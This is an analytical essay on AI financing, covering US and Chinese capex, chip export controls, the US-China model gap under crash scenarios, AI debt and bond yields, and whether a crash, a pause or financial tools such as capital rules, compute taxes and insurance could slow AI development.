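Hyperscalers' profits and private capital fund American AI. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put private AI investment in the US at $285.9 billion, Caixin Global (2026) reports. In China, the big internet companies also spend their own cash, but the state has a much larger role. In 2024 the finance ministry and the largest state banks invested in a 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) chip fund. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised AI companies 1 trillion yuan of financing over five years. Local governments subsidize electricity for data centers that use Chinese chips.

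The Chinese government publishes no total for its AI spending. Bank of America estimated in mid-2025 that the state would spend up to 400 billion yuan (about $56 billion) that year, more than half of the country's AI capex.

China's three biggest private spenders raised their budgets sharply in 2026. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has discussed spending up to $70 billion in 2026 and perhaps $100 billion in 2027, according to 丁's *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI？* (2026). Tencent spent 166.2 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026). Alibaba's capital expenditure in Q3 was 50.477 billion yuan, according to 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026).

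| Company | Capex | Signs of financial strain |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | up to $70 billion in 2026 | first-half profit fell to $20 billion; $29.6 billion loan |
| Tencent | $24.8 billion, January to September 2026 | negative free cash flow in the third quarter |
| Alibaba | $17.6 billion, April to September 2026 | free cash flow of –$5.1 billion in the third quarter; $10 billion share sale |

If ByteDance spends the full amount and the other two keep up their recent pace, the three will spend about $140 billion in 2026. That is about a fifth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend.

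Strong Chinese borrowers pay little for credit. ByteDance's loan costs 0.68 percentage points more than SOFR, a short-term dollar rate that stays close to the Fed's benchmark, so ByteDance would pay about 4.5% at late-2026 rates. Borrowing in yuan can be even cheaper. China's one-year loan prime rate, the benchmark for bank loans to companies, fell to 3% in May 2025. If US rates rose by one point, the loan would cost ByteDance about $300 million more a year, less than 1% of its profit.

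### The case that a crash would help China

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could gain from an American crash in the long run. It sets out this chain of events:

1. Models stop improving quickly and too few users pay for them, so investors lose faith in American AI companies.
2. The companies shrink, lay off skilled staff and raise prices.
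3. They turn to premium customers and to military contracts, because government money is more reliable.
4. Chinese companies take over the customers they leave behind, especially in developing countries, by offering cheap open models.
5. Those customers build Chinese AI into their infrastructure, which makes it harder to switch with every layer they add.
6. Chinese systems become the standard in much of the world.

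Chatham House thinks Chinese companies could withstand a Western credit shock because they draw on a mix of state investment, subsidies and private capital. It describes this as only one hypothetical future and says China isn't fully protected from financial shocks.

Models have kept improving despite the expectation that they would plateau, and Anthropic's revenue has grown quickly. A crash could still happen without a plateau, for example if labs' revenue grew too slowly to pay for the computing they have ordered. But labs tied to fixed computing contracts might then lower their prices to use idle chips, which would leave less room for Chinese competitors.

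The argument is also mostly about who uses AI. Chinese companies could win most customers in Indonesia or Kenya and still have weaker models than the best American labs.

### Chips matter more than money

Chinese labs are short of chips more than money, which is a better reason to expect them to be resilient. As long as chips are the binding constraint, a lab would lose little compute from a moderate budget cut and gain little from a larger budget.

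ByteDance's loan is good evidence that money isn't the main limit for the largest companies. The company asked for $20 billion and banks offered more than $30 billion, although Asia's loan market had just had its weakest first half in 16 years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in November that changing rules on access to compute might force Alibaba to lower its long-term data center target and its total investment. The target was 20 gigawatts, according to *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (王, 2026). Wu also cut his forecast of cloud growth for the next fiscal year from 50% to 30–45%.

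Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said tighter chip supply would probably delay the company's next model (郑, 2026, *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*). In November, DeepSeek began cutting off long conversations with non-paying users to save compute (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*).

Alibaba's cash outflow would be a reason to spend less even without export controls, and executives would rather blame Washington than their own finances. But the restrictions did become much tighter that month. Chinese labs had been renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which was legal because the chips never entered China. On November 16 the US government extended its controls to this remote access. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centers serving Chinese companies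 must now identify their end users, and that chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, face additional licensing requirements.

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may not release it until 2027. The delay began before the new rule, partly because American labs had become better at stopping competitors from training on their models' answers.

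Chinese chips can replace some of the missing compute. Lau says they are already good enough for serving customers. Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on chips from its own subsidiary, and it plans to start mass production of a chip three times as powerful in early 2027. A crash on Wall Street would not speed up the expansion of China's chip production. More money could pay for more factories, but these take years to build, and US-led export controls restrict the machines they need.

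### How a crash could still reach Chinese labs

If American companies canceled orders, Nvidia would have spare chips and a strong reason to ask Washington for permission to sell them to China. Such a request worked in December 2025, when President Trump said he would allow exports of the H200, an advanced but older chip, to approved Chinese customers. Policy can also tighten quickly, as it did with the November 2026 rule.

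Data center owners would also be tempted to evade the controls. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, to $7.19 an hour, and data centers in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. For now, the controls are freeing up compute for American labs. In a crash, there might be no American customers, and some owners might stop checking who their tenants were. Even a small amount of evasion would matter, because chips worth 5% of the four American companies' 2026 capex would equal about a quarter of what ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are spending.

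Chinese companies could also buy parts legally at lower prices. Alibaba attributes some of its higher capex to rising component prices, and Lau expects equipment to be much cheaper by 2028. A collapse in American orders could bring those lower prices sooner.

A crash would probably send more customers to Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a broad comparison of text answers and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But a company that runs Kimi on its own computers doesn't necessarily pay Moonshot anything. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue was about $300 million in June, NDTV reports. If that grew tenfold, it would still be less than 4% of Anthropic's revenue in October. Moonshot would also need chips to serve paying customers, and it would have to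 take them from research.

Researchers could be more valuable to China. Many of the best AI researchers in the United States grew up in China, and some would go back if American labs laid them off. They would bring knowledge of the labs' secret training methods, which could partly make up for China's lack of chips. It is hard to predict how many would leave, because Google and Anthropic would compete to hire them.

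The financial links could also hurt Chinese labs. More than 30% of ByteDance's revenue comes from abroad, according to 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026), and Citi and JPMorgan coordinated its loan. In September, Z.ai was trying to raise $5 billion by selling shares and convertible bonds, and Moonshot is preparing to list in Hong Kong. These smaller labs have no large, established business to pay for compute, so they could run short of both money and chips if the stock market closed to new offerings.

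### How long it would take to close the gap

Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI data through early 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing center, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

Kimi K3 seemed to narrow the gap in July, and Axios suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. But Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.8 as its flagship, and government testers found that Kimi was well behind the best models at cyberattacks (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3% in October, a record low. A few points on a test can take many months to gain, so a small percentage gap is a poor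 guide to how many months behind China is. By late November the outlook for Chinese labs had worsened, and Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that they could fall up to nine months behind.

CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap between American and Chinese labs is a reasonable starting point. Suppose American labs slow to a fraction f of their normal speed, while Chinese labs continue at the normal American speed, which they have roughly matched since 2023, given that the gap has stayed fairly stable. The gap then closes after 8 / (1 − f) months, or 16 months if American labs move at half speed.

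This is too simple, because Chinese labs get some of their progress from American ones. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) distinguishes what Chinese labs achieve with their own chips, data and staff from what they get from the United States, for example by training on American models' answers or using smuggled chips. If a share s of Chinese progress slows along with American labs, the time becomes 8 / ((1 − s) × (1 − f)).

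| Speed of American labs | Months to close the gap, if Chinese labs don't slow down | If half of Chinese progress depends on American labs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of normal | 40 | 80 |
| Half of normal | 16 | 32 |
| Complete halt | 8 | 16 |

If the gap is really four months, all these times are half as long. Epoch AI's capability index gives a similar answer. On that index, the best open-weight models have averaged 8 points behind the best closed ones since January 2026, and the frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. If the leaders gained only 7 points a year while their followers kept gaining 14, the followers would catch up in about 14 months.

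Chip controls could make these times much longer. If they slowed Chinese labs to 75% of their normal speed while American labs slowed to half speed, the gap would take 32 months to close, even if no Chinese progress depended on American labs. If Moonshot's release interval doubled and the other Chinese labs slowed as much, the gap wouldn't close at all.

If the compute delays estimated in the previous section delayed American progress equally, a two-year share-price crash would set American labs back about five months. Their lead over Chinese labs would shrink from eight months to three, or to five and a half if half of Chinese progress depended on American labs. If hyperscalers could spend only their operating cash, the 14-month delay would let Chinese labs catch up or, with the same dependence, come within a month of doing so. Milder credit shocks than these two would change the lead by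 only a few weeks.

Even in the 16-month scenario, Chinese labs would catch up in early 2029 at the soonest, because the largest American labs have enough money and contracted compute to keep growing until late 2027.

### Trouble in China and help from Washington

These estimates assume that the shock stays in the West. A serious American recession would reduce Chinese exports, as it did in 2008, and cut the advertising and shopping revenue that pays for Chinese AI. Chinese technology shares have already fallen, with Hong Kong's Hang Seng Tech index dropping below 3,800 in October 2026, back to its September 2024 level, according to a Yicai headline. Alibaba's profit also depends heavily on rising markets. Its interest and investment income in the third quarter was 73.3 billion yuan, more than its entire net profit.

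A near-term credit shock would also come at a bad time for Alibaba, which expects its heaviest spending in 2027 and early 2028 and doesn't expect positive cash flow until late 2028. Its $10 billion share sale covers only about two quarters of cash outflow at the recent rate.

Beijing could fill a gap of that size fairly easily. In 2008 it announced a stimulus of 4 trillion yuan and financed much of it through state banks and local governments. Local governments now have large debts, but a few state banks could replace ByteDance's entire foreign loan. They would be less able to replace the dollar investors and foreign customers that a smaller lab needs to grow.

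The US government might also rescue American AI labs. In November 2025, after OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal backstop, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said there would be no bailout because other companies would replace any lab that failed. But the government had taken a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel three months earlier. Covering the $40 billion that OpenAI expects to burn in 2027 would cost less than 5% of what the US spends on defense each year. Replacing the hyperscalers' lost capex would be much harder, because in the most severe shock they would spend over $400 billion less than planned in 2027, and many members of the new Congress campaigned against data centers.

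Political support for a rescue and for stricter export controls would probably grow as Chinese labs got closer. A long American slowdown in which Washington does nothing and Chinese labs keep their normal speed is therefore the least likely of these scenarios, although China would gain the most from it.

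## Financial conditions as a brake on AI, by accident or by design

AI companies could slow themselves down by borrowing so much that interest rates rise for everyone. Governments could also restrict the industry's access to money on purpose.

### AI borrowing and bond yields

When AI companies sell more bonds, they compete for savings with governments, home buyers and other businesses. Lenders can then ask for higher rates, which makes the next data center more expensive. On September 16, 2026, Fed Chair Kevin Warsh said of this competition, "I think it partly explains the increase in yields." Roytburg notes that Warsh didn't mention the federal deficit, which most bond investors blame for the increase.

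Economists usually worry that government borrowing will leave less money for companies. In *Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd*, Ma (2026) describes the reverse, where investors buy hyperscalers' bonds instead of Treasuries and the government has to offer higher yields to find enough buyers.

A long bond at a fixed rate loses value when interest rates rise, and investors will hold only so much of that risk. The Dallas Fed note *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls) identifies three ways in which AI companies may add to it. They sell long-term bonds. They also borrow from private credit funds at varying rates, then use swaps to exchange the varying payments for fixed ones, which passes the risk to someone else. And they may displace banks in the bond market, which usually swap the fixed rates on their own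 bonds for varying ones and so add little of this risk. Ramaswamy told BNN Bloomberg (2026) that the swaps alone had the same effect in one quarter as selling about $50 billion of ten-year bonds. For comparison, the Treasury sold $540 billion of ten-year notes in a year.

The bond manager PIMCO is skeptical that AI borrowing is the main reason yields have risen. Karoui's *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield* splits the ten-year yield into the short-term rates investors expect over the decade and the term premium, the extra return they want for committing their money for that long. If investors were struggling to absorb AI bonds, the term premium should have risen most. Between late February and late May 2026, the yield rose 51 basis points, of which 38 came from expected rates and only 13 from the term premium.

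This calculation ends before the yield reached 5% in September. It also doesn't rule out an effect from AI, because data center spending strengthens the economy, which leads investors to expect higher rates from the Fed. In a later note, PIMCO accepts that AI investment may be raising real rates (interest rates after inflation) but finds little evidence that AI bonds are crowding out Treasuries.

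MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) adds that hyperscalers' bonds compete less directly with Treasuries now that their spreads have widened. The amount of AI debt could still raise all yields. But MSCI thinks banks may be close to their limits on lending to individual hyperscalers. The price of the default insurance that banks buy to stay within these limits has risen even more than the spreads on hyperscalers' bonds.

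AI shares fell after the November midterm elections as investors feared tighter rules for data centers. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) argues that if AI had been pushing up long-term yields, those yields should have dropped too. The yield that markets implied for a ten-year bond starting ten years later didn't drop, and Brooks concludes that government deficits were keeping yields high. The evidence is weak because it covers only one week, which also brought a surprisingly strong jobs report, and because a fall in share prices doesn't cancel planned borrowing.

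The direct effect of AI borrowing on yields is probably small. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that each additional percentage point of government debt relative to GDP raises long-term rates by about two basis points. Morgan Stanley forecasts $570 billion of AI debt worldwide in 2026, which is a little under 2% of US GDP. If AI debt affects yields as government debt does, it would add about four basis points. Even a yield increase of a full percentage point would add only 3.5% to the yearly cost of the one-gigawatt site from earlier examples.

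David Woo, a former Wall Street strategist, expects a stronger effect through the whole economy. In July 2026, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, he argued that the AI boom and high real interest rates couldn't both last beyond the end of the year. He said either the boom would collapse on its own, or strong economic data would push rates up until they ended it. AI shares fell sharply between June and mid-November but then rallied, and the ten-year yield was still around 5% in early December.

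### Whether expecting powerful AI raises interest rates

Interest rates might rise because people expect AI to change the world, even if AI companies borrowed nothing. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from the way people spread their spending over time. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today. So do people who expect AI to kill everyone. When people save less, borrowers have to pay more. In a standard model, the real interest rate is

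r = ρ + p + θ × g

ρ measures people's impatience, p is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and θ measures how strongly people prefer steady spending. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and p is zero, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Chow and colleagues use 30% growth as the threshold for transformative AI that follows human values. If investors were certain that such growth would begin in ten years, a twenty-year bond would have to pay about 17% a year after inflation.

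No major government pays anything close to that. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first posted their argument online, they concluded from low long-term real rates that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong. In August 2026, Robertson (2026) reported in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that real borrowing costs in major economies had reached their highest in more than a decade. But governments were also selling more bonds, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors expect from AI.

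Researchers also disagree about the link between growth and real rates. Chow and colleagues find that higher real rates preceded faster growth in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Econbrowser's *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?* (2026) cites older research in which the link is clear in a simple model but doubtful in the data.

Interest rates have mostly fallen on news about AI, although the theory predicts that they would rise. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi) found that long-term yields fell around major model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* found that a market measure of real rates five to ten years ahead fell by a total of about one percentage point on 43 release days since January 2023, although it rose by about one point over the whole period.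 *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) found that four estimates of the natural rate, the real rate that keeps the economy steady, also fell around AI releases, by 23 to 35 basis points in total.

One possible reason is that people who fear losing their jobs to AI save more. Faster growth would also improve the government's finances. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Lustig, Kung and Paron, 2026) calculates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would lower Treasury yields by about 0.7 percentage points if investors fully believed in it. But the overall effect of AI releases may be smaller than these studies suggest, because *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) found that yields moved in opposite directions after releases of open and closed models.

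Studies of release days capture only surprises about AI's abilities. They would miss investors gradually learning how much money data centers need, so they don't contradict Warsh.

If expectations of transformative AI raised interest rates, AI companies might be among the last to slow down, because they would also expect higher returns. Home builders and governments would pay the higher rates without the same increase in expected returns.

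### A crash compared with a deliberate pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all labs to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The major labs did not pause. The table compares a financial crash with a government-enforced pause of this kind.

| | Crash | Enforced pause on training |
|---|---|---|
| Who stops | Companies that run out of money, whatever they are building | Labs that want to train models above a set limit |
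| For how long | Until investors return | Until a set date, or until labs meet safety conditions |
| What piles up | Better methods, and idle chips if demand has collapsed | Better methods and new chips, unless the rules limit those too |
| Safety work | Probably cut along with other research | Continues, possibly with staff and compute from paused projects |
| Rivals abroad | Slow down if they share investors, customers or suppliers | Slow down if their governments take part |

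The richest companies would survive a crash, but they aren't necessarily the most careful ones. A neocloud that rents chips to hospitals could fail while the most advanced lab kept training models.

The Fed would probably try to shorten a crash. It cut its benchmark rate from 6.5% to 1.75% in 2001, after the dot-com boom ended. Similar cuts would help surviving AI companies borrow again, but they wouldn't exempt a lab from a ban on training.

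Chips and methods that accumulate during a slowdown could allow a sudden jump in capability afterward, often called an overhang. Suppose a lab normally increases its compute every year, but a pause stops it from training larger models for a year. If it keeps buying chips, its first training run after the pause can be as large as the one it had planned for that date, so it makes up much of the delay. If a crash instead prevents it from adding compute for a year, it stays about a year behind. A crash could therefore cause a longer delay than a pause of the same length, unless the pause also limited chip purchases.

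A long pause might also cause a crash. Labs would still owe money under their computing contracts, and investors would have less reason to pay for chips that labs couldn't use for training.

A commenter on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* guesses that a crash might leave the models of 2031 with as little as a third of the training compute they would otherwise have. That reduction equals roughly one year of growth in the commenter's projection.

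OpenAI used its pause in September 2026 to do safety research. Companies that need to save money may instead cut safety work. In early 2023 Microsoft eliminated a team that worked on AI ethics as part of 10,000 job cuts, though it kept a separate office that sets its rules for AI.

Based on the estimates in the previous section, a two-year share-price crash could cut the American lead over China from eight months to three. If the United States paused alone, Chinese labs could catch up at least as quickly. An agreement between the two governments could slow both, but each would need a way to check that the other was complying.

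### Financial tools for slowing AI

No regulator appears to have seriously proposed using bank capital rules or exposure limits to slow AI, but there are precedents in other fields. The campaign group Finance Watch wants banks to fund new fossil fuel lending entirely with shareholders' money. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, adopted a similar requirement for the riskiest crypto assets in 2022.

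Suppose a bank funds 8% of a data center loan with shareholders' money, which costs 12% a year, and the rest with deposits and bonds that cost 5%. If regulators raised the required share to 12%, funding the loan would cost the bank 0.28 percentage points more a year. If they raised it to 100%, it would cost 6.4 points more than at 8%, and most such lending would probably stop.

Developers could turn to private credit funds, bond investors or foreign banks, and hyperscalers could use their own cash. Banks could also use default insurance to stay within an exposure limit, as they already do. These rules would be a crude way to reduce danger, because a bank lends against a building and a lease and often can't tell what the tenant will use its chips for.

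The US government has already tried attaching conditions to public support for AI. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centers, with conditions on security and on assessing the models' risks to national security. President Trump revoked the order that July. A government that rescued an AI lab could set similar conditions, such as requiring the lab to let outside testers examine its models before release, but nobody appears to have drawn up detailed safety terms for a rescue.

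Conditions on public financial help can target dangerous work because they can depend on how a model performs in tests. But companies can avoid the conditions by turning down the help, which Google and Anthropic could currently afford to do. Public money also pays for more compute, so a rescue with strict conditions could make AI safer without slowing it down.

**Taxes on compute.** In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the government could take perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from the use of their models and redistribute it. Economists have also discussed taxing compute, mostly to replace income tax from workers who lose their jobs. A compute tax meant to slow AI doesn't appear to have a major sponsor.

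A 20% tax on computing hardware would raise the yearly cost of the one-gigawatt site by about 17%, slightly more than raising interest rates from 6% to 10% would. If budgets stayed the same, companies would reach each level of compute about two months later. A constant tax causes this delay only once, so the government would have to keep raising the tax to keep slowing growth.

Companies could avoid the tax by putting chips in other countries and using them remotely. A flat tax would also make weather forecasting and safety experiments more expensive. A tax on very large training runs would be more precise, and the European Union already applies additional rules to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. But labs could respond by training smaller models on the outputs of larger ones, or by using more compute per answer.

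Regulators could make companies disclose all their guarantees and lease commitments. S&P's warning about hidden exposure to AI debt is a good reason to do so, but nobody appears to have seriously proposed financial disclosure as a way to slow AI. Weak borrowers would probably find it harder to raise money, while strong ones might find it easier because lenders would worry less. Companies could still hide some obligations in private or foreign entities.

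Safety disclosures can help show whether a model is dangerous, which financial reports don't cover. A law that California passed in 2025 requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Lenders and insurers could use that information if they had a financial reason to care.

In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts impose additional damages on AI developers after smaller accidents, to reflect the risk of disasters too large for any company to pay for. He also proposed that the law require developers to carry liability insurance. Insurers would then charge more for riskier models or refuse to cover them.

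Insurance premiums would be higher for dangerous work than for harmless work if insurers could measure the danger. But they have no data on AI catastrophes, and a lab might insure itself through a subsidiary. Some insurers would rather avoid the risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI from some policies. Unless the law requires insurance, labs could continue without it.

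Shareholders have less influence. Activist investors such as Arjuna Capital have asked technology companies for reports on AI risks, a much weaker request than asking them to slow down. At Meta and Anthropic, the voting rules leave ordinary shareholders almost no control. Investors who sell their shares in protest probably won't achieve much, because others can buy the shares. The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen found that ethical investors who did this changed companies' cost of capital too little to affect what those companies built.

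Ordinary regulation can also affect AI developers through financial markets before it takes effect. The fall in AI shares that Brooks studied began because investors expected tighter data center rules, and CoreWeave's borrowing costs rose at about the same time. A credible plan to restrict data center construction could therefore raise developers' cost of capital without any new financial rule.

### Whether people worried about AI should welcome a crash

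Remmelt argued in April 2025 that people who want to restrict AI companies should prepare for a crash. The series *Preparing for an AI Market Crash* (2025) includes the post "An AI crash is our best bet for restricting AI". Remmelt argues that executives short of money would struggle to resist restrictions, journalists would turn against these executives, and public anger over wasted money and harm could lead to lasting reforms. Remmelt prefers this to waiting for a shocking AI accident, because AI capable of causing one might already be too powerful.

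Remmelt also thinks AI safety researchers are badly prepared for a crash. Many advise companies and governments on the assumption that AI will soon be very powerful, and people would ridicule that assumption after a crash. Remmelt therefore wants funders to support a separate movement, and hopes for alliances with groups that already object to AI, such as artists, privacy advocates and families harmed by deepfakes.

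In the comments on Remmelt's post, Seth Herd complained that it didn't explain how anyone would take advantage of a crash. Knight Lee expected outrage only from investors who had lost money, and thought that researchers from bankrupt labs would remain influential elsewhere. Lee agreed with the post about alliances with other groups but wanted the safety movement to keep working with AI companies.

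Events since then support Remmelt's view that many people are angry about AI, but they also show that restrictions can pass without a crash. In November 2026, voters approved dozens of measures against AI infrastructure while companies were still building rapidly. A crash could even weaken this opposition by stopping the construction that people object to. A government trying to revive the economy might also relax its rules.

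After earlier crashes, US lawmakers mostly regulated finance. They tightened accounting rules after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, and banking rules after the 2008 crisis. An AI crash could similarly lead to strict rules for data center debt but none for dangerous models.

*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* argues that a burst bubble would mean that language models weren't leading to human-level AI, so researchers would have more time to make AI safe. But people would dismiss warnings about AI as marketing, many funders would move on, and talented young people would avoid the field. The argument for more time is weaker in late 2026, because models are still improving quickly. A crash now would more likely come from debt, high interest rates or disappointing revenue than from a technical dead end, so warnings about AI could lose credibility while the danger remained.

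Safety funding could also fall along with AI shares. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, two of the field's largest private funders, invested early in Anthropic, and Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook. Safety researchers have already lost one funder to a financial collapse, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in November 2022 and the FTX Future Fund, which supported AI safety among other causes, shut down.

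Funders can have a good reason to hold AI shares. Benjamin Todd's *AI stocks could crash* describes mission hedging, in which funders aim to have more money if AI progresses faster than expected and less if it progresses more slowly. But Todd warns that a crash could damage the field without delaying advanced AI much. Low morale could lead to infighting and then hostile press coverage, which would lower morale further.

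Whether a crash would give safety researchers more time depends on how much funding they lose. Suppose a foundation has 60% of its assets in AI shares, the shares fall by two-thirds, and it cuts its grants by 40% for two years. The researchers it supports would lose almost ten months' worth of work. The share-price crash estimated earlier would delay AI by only about five months, so they would get less done before each later milestone than without a crash. They would get more done only if the foundation cut its grants by less than about 21%. If hyperscalers had to make the severe cuts in the earlier estimate, the delay would be 14 months, and researchers would get more done as long as the foundation cut its grants by less than 58%.

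This calculation treats every month of safety work as equally useful. It also leaves out government institutes, which don't depend on AI shares but could lose funding in a recession. A foundation could protect its grants by selling some of its AI shares before a crash, though it would then have less to spend if AI advanced faster than expected.
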